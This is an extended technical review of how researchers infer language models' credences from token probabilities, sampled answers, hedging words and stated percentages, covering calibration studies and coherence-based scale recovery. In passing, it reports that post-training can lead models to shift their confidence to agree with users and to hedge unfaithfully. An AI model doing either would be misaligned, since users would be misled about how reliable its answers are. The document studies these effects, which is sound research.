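The normalised principle returns 0.65 divided by 0.80, or about 0.81. But it discards "Probably" along with "triangle", although "Probably" expresses an attitude to the claim. If a model gives "Probably" a probability of 0.98 and "Yes" and "No" 0.01 each, for example, it returns a credence of 0.5, even though the model almost always outputs "Probably".

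An evaluator could try to repair the rule by counting "Probably" as a partial yes. If the word expresses a credence of $w$, a weighted average for the original example is $(0.65 + 0.12w)/0.92$, which is 0.78 when $w$ is 0.6 and 0.82 when $w$ is 0.85. For the model that nearly always says "Probably", these values of $w$ give 0.60 and 0.84, so the answer depends almost entirely on the evaluator's assumption about the word. But the model's convention for using the word was one of the things she wanted to find out. The repair also treats every plain "Yes" as a credence of 1. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the strength of belief it expresses.

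A model may also give the answers different probabilities when the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", even though the meaning is the same. None of the three principles explains why one phrasing should count for more. Answers in whole sentences are harder still to handle, because infinitely many sentences amount to "yes".

### Temperature and sampling

The numbers that go into a bridge principle also depend on the user's settings. The softmax formula given earlier has an equivalent form that starts from the probabilities at a temperature of 1, written $p_k$:

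$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_i p_i^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, each probability is squared before the program rescales them to add up to 1, which favours tokens that were already likely. If the "others" in the example are eight tokens with a probability of 0.01 each, the three principles return:

| Temperature | Simple | Additive | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
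| 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

The network's weights are the same in every row.

Sampling rules also change how often each answer appears. Top-$k$ sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k = 2$, the model in the example would say "Yes" 79% of the time and "No" 21% of the time, and would never say "Probably". Top-$p$ sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold $p$. With a threshold of 0.5, only "Yes" is left, so the model would give the same answer in every trial. An evaluator who used this consistency to judge the model's confidence would be measuring the effect of her own sampling settings.

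Keeling and Street would combine a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, with top-$p$ sampling at $p = 1$, which leaves every token in the draw. The link to training is a good reason to avoid other settings, but a weaker reason to treat the resulting frequencies as credences. The network learned at a temperature of 1 to estimate which token comes next, and Keeling and Street admit that they have no positive account of how those estimates would reliably reflect a credence in a proposition. The argument is also weaker after reward-based training, which does not aim to match how often people write something.

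The most probable token is the same at every temperature, but the most probable group of synonyms can change. If two ways of saying "yes" have a probability of 0.3 each at a temperature of 1 and "no" has 0.4, "yes" is more probable overall, but at a temperature of 0.25 "no" is. Probabilities from hosted models can also be noisy. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports that the probabilities obtained through OpenAI's interface varied between runs of the same prompt, even at a temperature of 0.

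### Grouping answers by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, applied the idea of adding up synonyms to whole sentences. They introduced semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings. The procedure has three steps:

1. The evaluator puts the same question to the model several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used ten answers per question.
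2. A language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each follows from the other, given the question.
3. The evaluator adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$ and computes the entropy of the totals for the question $x$:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

The result is zero if every answer has the same meaning, and it rises as the answers spread over more meanings. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94 if the three answers are counted separately and 0.33 if the two Paris answers are grouped together. If the model's probabilities are not available, the evaluator can use the share of sampled answers in each group, which works about as well.

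Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the measure could identify wrong answers. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, its score for telling right answers from wrong ones averaged 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.69. They sampled at a temperature of 1 but left out the least probable tokens, so their frequencies differ slightly from those that Keeling and Street's recommended setting would produce.

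The grouping step needs judgement. In one example, a model sometimes answered that a television service launched "in 1998" and sometimes "on 1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups and so treated the model as uncertain, though the model probably had no doubt about the date.

Semantic entropy removes the effect of conventions that change an answer's wording without changing its meaning, but not of conventions about how strongly to state an answer. "Probably Paris" does not imply "Paris", so the two belong in different groups. A model that alternates between them will seem less certain than one that sticks to either. A model that always answers "probably Paris" has zero semantic entropy, the same as one that always answers "definitely Paris".

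A habitual refusal also looks like certainty, because if a model has learned to answer "I don't know" to every question on some subject, all its answers fall into one group. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem with an entropy signal from text generation, which cannot separate trained refusals from confident correct answers because the refusals have such low entropy. An evaluator can read the refusals and exclude them, but she then has no measure of what the model believes about those questions.

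Semantic entropy can miss errors that a model makes consistently. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), it scored only 0.58 at telling right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. This is a weakness in an error detector but not necessarily in a measure of belief, since a model that repeats a misconception in every sample may well believe it.

Semantic entropy is also not a credence, since it measures the spread of the answers and not the support for any one of them. It would still be 0.33 if the model answered "London" 90% of the time and "Paris" 10%. An evaluator who wants a number for a particular proposition can use the total probability of the group of answers that express it, which is 0.9 for Paris in the original example. This applies the additive principle to an open question, and the result depends on the sampling settings in the same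 way.

### What people write and what happens

Even if answers were grouped perfectly by meaning, how often people write something would still differ from how often it happens. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) distinguish three questions that an output probability might be used to answer: how people would continue a text, which response is best, and how likely an event is.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. If a model is continuing a story about the coin, its probabilities should reflect how people write about coin tosses, and Wagner and Abend cite evidence that models favour "heads" even when the prompt says the coin is fair. The probability is also split between wordings such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads". Grouping answers that mean the same thing deals with that, but it is unclear which group "probably heads" belongs in. If the model has to predict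 the toss instead, it will be right 60% of the time by always saying "heads", but only 52% of the time by saying "heads" in 60% of its answers and "tails" in the rest. So a model whose credence in heads is 0.6 does best by giving "heads" a probability near 1.

Writers also leave out what readers already know. Models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Other frequencies reflect how many people hold a view. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that answers "Earth is flat" 10% of the time, in line with a survey of American adults. The 10% would reflect how common the belief is among the people the model learned from, so an evaluator would be wrong to read it as the model's own credence.

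They conclude that researchers make a category error when they compare a post-trained model's output probabilities with its accuracy and call the gap overconfidence. If a model's best guess at someone's birthday is 22 March 1958, it should give that date every time, whether or not it adds that it isn't sure. This argument is persuasive for questions that ask for an answer. It also shows that output probabilities depend on reporting policies, because "always give the best guess" is a reporting policy.

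Wagner and Abend recommend asking models to state probabilities explicitly. This makes sense for someone who wants forecasts, and they cite evidence that stated probabilities are better calibrated than token probabilities, though often still poorly calibrated. It is less useful to an evaluator who turned to token probabilities because she could not tell what the model's stated probabilities meant.

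### Stated answers and continued text

*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compares models' answers about probabilities with how they continue a text. (The paper's earlier title asked whether language models exhibit cognitive dissonance.) The researchers gave ten models about 1,300 scenarios involving dice, coins, arbitrary choices and invented medical statistics, each written both as a multiple-choice question and as an unfinished text that stopped just before the outcome.

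In their main example, 18% of a hospital's healthcare workers work in surgical wards. Burnout affects 8% of that group and 16% of the others, while anxiety affects 13% and 10%. Sam works at the hospital, but the text does not mention which ward. His chance of burnout is therefore about 14.6%, higher than his chance of anxiety, which is about 10.5%. When asked how likely Sam was to have anxiety, Llama-3.3-70B gave the correct option, 11%, a probability of 99.96%. But when it completed a sentence about the condition Sam was most likely to have, it gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08%.

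These questions differ slightly, because a model could work out the figure for anxiety without comparing it with burnout. Even so, the model made a mistake. Wagner and Abend's argument explains why a model might put 99% on its best guess, but not why it would guess the less likely condition. The model then calculated 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety but still concluded that anxiety was the most likely, so no single set of credences fits both its figures and its conclusion.

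Other results are easier to explain as habits of writing. For a single roll of a fair die, Llama-3.3-70B spread its probability almost evenly over the six faces. When the text also mentioned an earlier roll, the probabilities shifted towards or away from the earlier result, although the two rolls were independent. When a text described options labelled with letters as equally likely, models still favoured "A". They gave it a probability of 0.72 to 0.99 with two options and 0.24 to 0.79 with six, where an even split would be 0.17. Yet when they answered multiple-choice questions, they correctly described the options as equally likely.

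Mondal and colleagues suggest that the probability of a continuation could count as the model's credence about the outcome. On that view, a model that gives "A" a probability of 0.9 but states a different one when asked is close to certain of "A" and misreports its credence. But the model may believe that the options are equally likely and favour "A" because writers often pick the first item on a list. The token probability and the stated probability can't both accurately express the same credence, but the mismatch doesn't show which of them is misleading.

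Their method resembles the normalised principle, since they kept only a list of expected continuations and rescaled the probabilities of those continuations. The discarded share of the probability was usually small, at most 0.02 on average in the dice scenarios. But for one Mistral model it reached 0.25 in the medical scenarios, because the model tended to start with the asterisks that put a word in bold type.

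*From Model Choice to Model Belief* also found, in a study of demand, that the choice probabilities a model stated differed from those implied by its choices. The paper suggests that models may be unable to put these probabilities into words, much as people can't say exactly how strong their preferences are.

### What post-training changes

The evidence that output probabilities track truth is better for models before post-training than after it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics. Base models, which have only been pretrained, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly.

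Their explanation starts from a model whose most common answer appears in 70% of samples on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would help the network predict the text of correct answers, so pretraining should produce this easy improvement. But the network can make this adjustment only if it can predict its answer before writing the first word. This fits their finding that base models lost their calibration on mathematics and became underconfident when they reasoned step by step. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it.

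This partly supplies the account that Keeling and Street found missing, because it gives a reason for answer frequencies to carry information about truth. It is still limited evidence of belief, since the network only has to predict its own answers, not identify the correct one. Quiz questions are also a favourable case, because the answers people write to them are usually true, unlike what people write about bananas.

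Post-training often harms calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that it does so even when accuracy improves, and that it can lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version was fairly well calibrated, as was a version fine-tuned on example answers, a method that still rewards accurate prediction of text. The third version was fine-tuned and then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and it was significantly miscalibrated.

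*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) found that post-training can also make a model's answers much more uniform. All ten sampled answers had the same meaning for 1% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B, and for 28.5% with the post-trained version. On such questions, semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. In Liu's main test, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the share of these questions only from 40% to 38%. However, the effect depends on the training recipe, and one model trained with DPO and further reinforcement learning showed it for only 0.5% of questions.

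More uniform answers could mean that the model has become more certain, or that it has learned to give its best guess every time. Preference training supplies little new evidence about trivia, which favours the second explanation. Another of Liu's results also favours it. On questions where all the sampled answers agreed, the model's uncertainty over individual tokens still separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance, with a score of 0.60, so some sign of doubt remained in the probabilities after it had stopped affecting the answers. This evidence is modest, since uncertainty over tokens also includes uncertainty about wording. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) offers a third explanation. It argues mathematically that reinforcement learning can raise a model's confidence because the network's internal representations are so similar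 to one another, in which case the increase would be partly a side effect of how training changes the network.

Developers can also train a model's answer frequencies directly. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on artificial mathematical distributions to make their random choices follow the intended odds more closely, and the improvement carried over to new distributions and to ordinary language. A model trained this way might say "heads" in 60% of its answers because it has learned to produce answers at a requested rate. If its answer frequencies match its stated probabilities, an evaluator needs to know about that training before treating the match as evidence of a credence.

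## What uncertainty words and percentages mean in a model's output

An evaluator who wants to compare how often a model gives an answer with how sure it sounds has to know what words such as "likely" mean in the model's output. The simplest approach is to ask the model to translate them into numbers. Researchers have asked people the same question since the 1960s, so human answers are available for comparison.

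### How people use these words

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several older studies into a table of 115 phrases. On average, people put "almost certain" at 0.92, "likely" at 0.655 and "possible" at 0.46, but individuals vary a great deal. In one of the older studies, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ran from 0.55 to 0.85, so the two readings compared above, 0.6 and 0.85, both fall within ordinary usage. "Possible" is even vaguer, covering anything from 0.17 to 0.89 in studies cited by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*.

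The setting also affects how people interpret uncertainty words. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Speakers also hedge to be polite or to avoid blame, and listeners can allow for this. The average probability people assign to "possible" therefore reflects both the word's conventional meaning and speakers' reasons for hedging, which makes it a less neutral standard than it appears.

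### Asking models for a number

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 phrases ranging from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times to give each phrase a whole number from 0 to 100, and compared the averages with a summary of 20 human studies.

On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people and put "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people do. They differed most on "possible", which they put at about 51 and people at about 37. (The human figure is itself uncertain, since the table by Duan and colleagues has 46.)

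Apart from the three fixed points, the models tended to give higher numbers than people did. The gap was about 2 points larger for negative phrases such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but this difference was only borderline statistically significant, and Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive. The general upward shift is better established. If a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may take the risk to be lower than the number the model gives for that word.

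The shift also brings the percentages for opposite phrases closer to adding up to 100. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" totaled about 96, compared with 85 for people.

In another version of the test, the models also had to explain their numbers, which made most of them more consistent across trials but introduced some odd mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B once rated "almost certain" at 1% because it was estimating how often the prompt's wording would occur in ordinary text. So a strange number can come from a misunderstood question rather than an unusual convention for using the phrase.

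### The round-trip test

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model's translations were consistent in both directions. They asked the model for a phrase that described a number, then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. If 70 became "likely" and "likely" became 80, the error was 10. They ran this test 150 times on each model.

A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25. Even a perfectly consistent model would make some errors, because it has fewer phrases than there are numbers. If it uses $k$ evenly spaced values, each one stands for a stretch of $100/k$ points, and the average distance from the middle of a stretch is a quarter of its length:

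$$\text{smallest possible average error} = \frac{25}{k}$$

GPT-5.5 used 15 different values, so its smallest possible error was about 1.7. Its actual error was 4.5, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Four models did worse than they would have by always answering 50. One of them, Mistral-7B, did no better than a random pairing of its own answers with the original numbers. Asking what "likely" means on a scale from 0 to 100 makes little sense for a model like that.

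A low error means that the model uses uncertainty words consistently, but its usage may still be unusual. A model that wrote "likely" for 30% and read it as 30% would get a perfect score. The prompt supplies the number that the model describes, so the test measures the model's vocabulary without involving its own credence. The evaluator still has to assume that the model uses the words the same way in ordinary answers, such as an answer to a question about a drug.

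### Gendered wording and prompts in Chinese

A good test of a convention is to change something that shouldn't affect it. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal did this with 17 phrases set in short passages in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024; published in *npj Complexity* in 2026). They compared answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Llama 2 models and the Chinese model ERNIE-4 with survey answers from 123 people.

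GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points above the human one, while the two medians for "almost certain" were equal. Kejriwal's own summary, *'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI* (2026), gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% when a reader takes it to mean about 65%. In the preprint, GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of the 17 phrases and GPT-3.5 on 11. Ballon's university news article, *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, gives 13 of 17 for the published version. These are old models, and the averages from Petridis and colleagues imply a smaller excess of about 5 points each for "likely" and "unlikely".

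When the passages contained "he" or "she", the GPT models' answers varied less, and for some phrases a model gave the same number every time. Kejriwal writes that estimates often became more rigid when a prompt changed from "he" to "she", but the preprint found almost no difference between the two pronouns. Ballon more accurately describes the result as an effect of gendered wording, whichever pronoun is used. A pronoun gives no information about how probable an event is, so the effect must come from how the models handle the words. But each comparison uses only 10 to 15 answers per phrase.

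Translating the prompts into Chinese made little difference for most phrases. The median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points in both GPT models, and the median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. The translation may have changed the meaning of "we doubt", because a common Chinese word for "doubt", *huaiyi*, can also mean "suspect", and someone who suspects that a claim is true thinks it fairly probable.

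Tang and colleagues also came closer to testing how a model chooses its own words. They gave GPT-4 a list of 20 measured heights and asked it to complete a sentence about whether the next one would be below 99, using one of five phrases from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not". In their example, 12 of the 20 heights are below 99, so a sensible estimate is about 0.6. GPT-4 did better than chance on all the measures of consistency, but it often kept the same phrase when the probability rose. Either it used each phrase for a wide range of probabilities or it did not estimate the probabilities well. This kind of experiment can't show which, because the evaluator can work out a sensible estimate from the data but doesn't know what the model estimated.

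### Reading another speaker's confidence

The probability a model gives for "likely" might also depend on whether the model treats the claim being described as true. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. They wrote sentences of the form "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked for the probability from Maria's point of view, so the reader's own opinion of the claim should not matter.

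The researchers combined 14 phrases with 60 statements that no reader could check, such as the one about the pets, and with 60 simple facts and falsehoods, such as which painter made the *Mona Lisa*. Ten models and about 90 people answered the questions in each part. The researchers scored each answer by the percentage of people who had given the same number for that phrase in the uncheckable statements. On those statements, seven of the ten models agreed with the human answers better than the average person did.

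On the checkable statements, average agreement fell by 4.3 points for the models and 0.9 for people. Across the six best models, the average estimate of the speaker's confidence was 7.0 points lower when the statement was false than when it was true, and the gap was 49.5 points for the word "possible". People showed a much smaller difference.

Belem and colleagues repeated the test with 400 statements from school science. Nine of the ten models again gave significantly different answers for true and false statements, with gaps of about 6 to 17 points. When the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 1 instead of taking the most probable one, the gap persisted, at 11.4 points for GPT-4o and 27.9 for ChatGPT. In a separate check, four of the models could identify most of the facts and falsehoods correctly, which supports the researchers' explanation that models confuse their own beliefs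 with the speaker's.

Some shift would be reasonable even without any confusion. Suppose Maria says it is "possible" that Lima is the capital of Peru. A reader can't infer much about her credence from the word alone, but most people who know anything about Peru believe that Lima is its capital, so a sensible reader might guess that she thinks so too. This would also explain why the gap was largest for such a vague word, but not why the models shifted so much more than people who read the same kinds of sentences.

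Later work on a related task suggests another cause of the gap. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* (2026) tested how well nine models recognise what a user says they believe, using 18 ways of stating a belief. Accuracy on false claims rose from 51% to 88% when the prompt told the models not to fact-check, and the weakness depended heavily on how the user phrased the belief. The models were apparently judging whether the claim was true. They were not asked how strongly the user held the belief, so this does not directly replicate the earlier experiment, but the same instruction could easily be added to the sentences about Maria. If that closed the gap, the cause would have been that the models misread the task, and their interpretation of "possible" might be more consistent than it seems.

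Either way, an evaluator can't safely use neutral sentences to measure what "likely" means to a model and then apply the figure to claims the model has a view on. The 7-point average gap is small next to the 25-point difference between 0.6 and 0.85, but the gap for "possible" is twice that difference.

### How models use percentages

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that models use only a small part of the percentage scale when they report their confidence. They asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 different numbers, and the three it used most made up 78% to 92% of its reports.

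Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and 85% of those answers were right. Dai and Wang conclude that a model's most frequent number works as a default output. But a model that reported its real degree of belief, and was overconfident, would show the same gap between reported confidence and accuracy. The reports still carried some information, because in every model higher numbers went with correct answers more often than chance.

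A model that prefers round numbers may still have finer degrees of belief. Ulmer and colleagues note that people usually treat multiples of 5 as approximations, and say 50 when they mean 47. The experiment also ran at a temperature of 0, so each report was the model's most probable number, even if another was nearly as probable.

Changing the scale provides better evidence about convention, because it gives the model no new information about the question. Dai and Wang tried several scales, always labelling the ends as no confidence and absolute certainty. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' reports stayed bunched near the top. Suppose a model reports 90 on the ordinary scale. The same confidence on the 60 to 100 scale would be 96, which is nine tenths of the way up. If the model still reports 90, which is only three quarters of the way up, its stated confidence has fallen from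 0.9 to 0.75, although its credence presumably hasn't changed.

Models also kept to round numbers when the confidence scale had unusual limits, such as 0 to 73. This suggests that they use "90" partly as a stock phrase for "fairly sure", and that their choice of number depends less on the scale than it should.

Dai and Wang found that models reported their confidence better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. They measured how efficiently each model's reports separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with 1 meaning that no information was lost. The shorter scale raised the score from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. It has 21 points, as many as there are multiples of 5 from 0 to 100, so models that mostly use those multiples lose little resolution by switching. The models evidently had some information about which answers were right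 that their reports on the usual scale left out, so poor reports on that scale are weak evidence of poor credences.

### Scoring hedges by human meanings

To judge whether a model's hedges match its credences, an evaluator needs a figure for each. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, took the meaning of the words from human usage and the model's confidence from repeated answers. For each claim $i$ in a response, they compared two numbers:

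- **Decisiveness**, $D_i$, is the probability that a reader would give the claim from the wording alone. Another language model estimated it, and its estimates generally agreed with a survey of people.
- **Confidence**, $C_i$, is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that do not contradict the claim.

The faithfulness of a response with $n$ claims is then

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |D_i - C_i|.$$

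If a model says "I'm fairly sure it was 1961", a reader might take that as a decisiveness of 0.8. The model scores 0.9 if 70% of its other answers are compatible with 1961. To compare models, the researchers averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 on every answer. It averages about 0.5, and so does a model that hedges at random.

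The Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when they were only asked factual questions, because they did not hedge. Instructions to express uncertainty raised some scores, to 0.70 at best, but the models still often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones firmly. *MetaFaith* built on this approach and found that special instructions improved the match between hedging and consistency.

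In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to do better by the same standard. They sampled ten answers to each question, measured how much the answers agreed, and added a matching hedge from a table of the probabilities people attach to such words, in which "likely" means 0.55 to 0.70. They then trained the model on these hedged answers. The score of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on the main set of questions. The training changed how the model expressed confidence but hardly changed how often it gave each answer, which is one measure of its beliefs.

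Eikema and colleagues also tried a different vocabulary, with "reasonably possible" in place of "likely", and the trained model scored 0.80. It could score this high because they had changed the examples in the scoring prompt to match the new vocabulary. In the table by Duan and colleagues, people take "reasonably possible" to mean a probability of only 0.50. Like GPT-3 with its meaningless labels, the model had learned the meanings its developers chose. An evaluator who didn't know this history and read the model's hedges by ordinary human usage would think it less confident than its developers intended it to sound.

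### Fitting the meanings to the model

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, defined uncertainty words separately for each model, based on its own answers, instead of assuming that models mean what people mean. If a model's repeated answers agree 85% of the time, on average, when it writes "likely", then "likely" means 0.85 for that model. They calculated these values for 13 models on 11 sets of questions.

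The meanings were fairly stable within one set of questions, but less so across sets. For GPT-5, the figure for a hedge was off by an average of 0.11 on new questions from the same set and 0.26 on a different set. Qwen3-32B reliably distinguished hedging from not hedging, but not one hedge from another. The correlation between the orders of its phrases on different sets was 0.88 when the researchers counted unhedged sentences as a kind of hedge, and 0.27 when they left those sentences out.

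Liu and Cohan conclude that models don't apply even their own conventions consistently. This is plausible for the order of the phrases, but it doesn't follow from the shifting averages. Suppose a model writes "likely" for every credence between 0.5 and 0.9. Most of those credences might be near 0.85 on an easy quiz and near 0.55 on a hard one, so the average would change by about 0.3 even though the rule stayed the same. In all 13 models, the averages tended to be higher on question sets where the model was more accurate. A better test would check whether the model uses "likely" equally often on both quizzes for answers with a confidence near 0.7.

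Duan and colleagues instead fitted the meanings to accuracy. Their method, VOCAL, gives each phrase the number that best predicts whether the answers containing it are correct. In the simplest case, a phrase appears alone in $N$ answers, of which $k$ are correct. The method then chooses the value $c$ that minimises

$$-k \ln c - (N-k)\ln(1-c),$$

and the minimum is at $c = k/N$. The "meaning" of the phrase is simply the share of correct answers. (When an answer contains several phrases, VOCAL averages their numbers, and it also pulls similar-looking phrases towards each other.)

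The fitted numbers are useful for detecting errors. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's hedges scored 0.41 at telling right answers from wrong ones when given their human meanings, which is worse than chance. The fitted numbers raised the score to about 0.6. However, they are hard to accept as an account of what the model means. On science questions, VOCAL put GPT-4o's "very likely" at 0.355 and its "likely" at 0.000. Perhaps the "likely" answers were few and mostly wrong, or the fit compensated for other phrases in the same answers. Either explanation is far more believable than GPT-4o using "likely" to mean "impossible". The prompt also told the model to include expressions of uncertainty, so some of the hedges may reflect that instruction rather than any doubt.

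VOCAL applies a very strong form of the principle of charity. It chooses the meanings that make the model's claims as well calibrated as possible, so it can't reveal overconfidence.

### One model, four verdicts

These methods can give different results for the same answers. For example, 60 of the 100 claims a model calls "likely" might be true, while 85% of its repeated answers agree on each claim and, like GPT-4, it translates "likely" as about 0.8 when asked.

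| How the evaluator decides what "likely" means | Meaning | What follows about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average human usage | 0.655 | It believes its claims more strongly than it says. |
| The model's own translation | 0.80 | It says roughly what it believes and is overconfident. |
| Agreement among its repeated answers | 0.85 | It says exactly what it believes and is overconfident. |
| Accuracy of its "likely" claims | 0.60 | Its words are perfectly calibrated. |

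The first three verdicts take agreement among repeated answers as the model's credence. By the measure that Yona and colleagues use, the model's faithfulness is $1 - |0.655 - 0.85|$, or about 0.8, and it hedges too much. By VOCAL's measure, its hedges are fine. If the model also reports sincerely, its credence must be 0.6, and the evaluator then has to explain why its answers agree 85% of the time. She could say that training taught it to give its best guess nearly every time, as training does with many models.

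Each method assumes one of the unknowns. If evaluators assume that the model follows human usage, they know the convention and must attribute any mismatch to the reporting policy. If they instead treat agreement among repeated answers as a measure of the model's credence, they can infer the convention by also assuming that its reports are sincere. They can infer the convention from accuracy only if the model's beliefs are calibrated and it reports them sincerely.

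If the repeated answers matched 60% of the time and the model translated "likely" as 0.6, the methods would nearly agree, with all the figures between 0.60 and 0.655. The simplest explanation would then be that the model has a credence of about 0.6 and uses "likely" much as people do. But training like that used by Eikema and colleagues could produce the same match between hedges and answer frequencies.

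## Using the laws of probability to recover the scale

An evaluator who doesn't know what a model means by "90%" can still check whether its reports on related claims obey the laws of probability. Credences that obey these laws are called coherent. If a model's credences are coherent but its reports are not, the pattern of violations may reveal the scale on which it reports. The complement rule, under which the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1, ruled out the cube-root scale above, but many other scales are compatible with it.

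### What the complement rule leaves open

Let $g$ again be the model's convention of expression, so that it reports a credence of $c$ as the number $r = g(c)$. The function increases steadily from $g(0) = 0$ to $g(1) = 1$, and the evaluator sees only $r$. If the credences are coherent and the reports for every claim and its denial also add up to 1, then

$$g(c) + g(1-c) = 1.$$

A literal scale, $g(c) = c$, satisfies this equation, but so do infinitely many others. The evaluator can draw any increasing curve from 0 to 0.5 over the lower half of the scale, and the equation then supplies the upper half. One example is

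$$g(c) = 3c^2 - 2c^3.$$

A model with this scale reports a credence of 0.25 as about 0.156 and a credence of 0.75 as about 0.844. The two reported numbers still add up to 1, so asking about both a claim and its denial would never reveal that the model sounds more certain than it is.

### How additivity fixes the scale

If two claims can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose four horses run a race that exactly one of them will win, and the model has a credence of 0.25 in each. On the scale above it would report:

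| Claim | Credence | Report |
|---|---|---|
| A particular horse wins | 0.25 | 0.156 |
| One of two particular horses wins | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| One of three particular horses wins | 0.75 | 0.844 |

The reports for two single horses add up to about 0.31, but the model reports 0.5 for the pair. That exposes the distortion.

The evaluator can also correct it without knowing the credences in advance. The model reports the same number for all four horses, so its credences in them must be equal. Only these four can win, so coherence requires each credence to be 0.25. She can then read the scale off the table. If the model reports 0.844 for the claim that a drug is safe, its credence is 0.75. A lottery with 100 tickets would give her the scale at every percentage point. The same method works when the model expresses its credences in words, if it uses them consistently.

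With a rich enough set of events, only one correction is possible. Suppose two different corrections both turned the reports into coherent credences, and let $h$ be the function that converts the first set of credences into the second. Both sets obey additivity, so

$$h(a+b) = h(a) + h(b)$$

whenever $a + b$ is at most 1. This is Cauchy's functional equation, and for an increasing function with $h(1) = 1$ it has a single solution:

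1. Certainty divides into $n$ equal parts, so $n \cdot h(1/n) = 1$ and $h(1/n) = 1/n$.
2. Joining $k$ of these parts gives $h(k/n) = k/n$.
3. Any other number lies between fractions as close to it as we like. Since $h$ is increasing, $h(c) = c$ there too.

The two corrections are therefore the same. In practice the result is less exact, because models use few distinct numbers. If a model writes "95" for a range of credences, the evaluator can recover only the range.

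### Coherent credences are an assumption

A model with a literal scale could produce the same table if its credences were 0.156 in each horse, 0.5 in each pair and 0.844 in each trio. Those credences are incoherent, since the ones for the four individual horses add up to only 0.625. But *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that don't fit together as probabilities. Recovering the scale therefore depends on assuming that the speaker is coherent, which is part of the principle of charity.

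An evaluator can at least test whether any fixed scale could connect coherent credences to the reports. A fixed scale has three consequences:

- **Order.** Rain and snow together can't be more probable than rain alone, and an increasing scale preserves that order. If a model rates the combination higher, the scale isn't to blame.
- **Wording.** Two descriptions of the same event get the same report.
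- **Subject.** If two exclusive claims about horses get the same reports as two exclusive claims about elections, "one or the other" must also get the same report in both cases.

If the reports pass these tests, a distorted scale is a simple explanation, though a regular error in the model's judgment would produce the same results. If the reports fail by more than random variation can explain, the model's credences are incoherent, or it reports them by a rule that changes from question to question.

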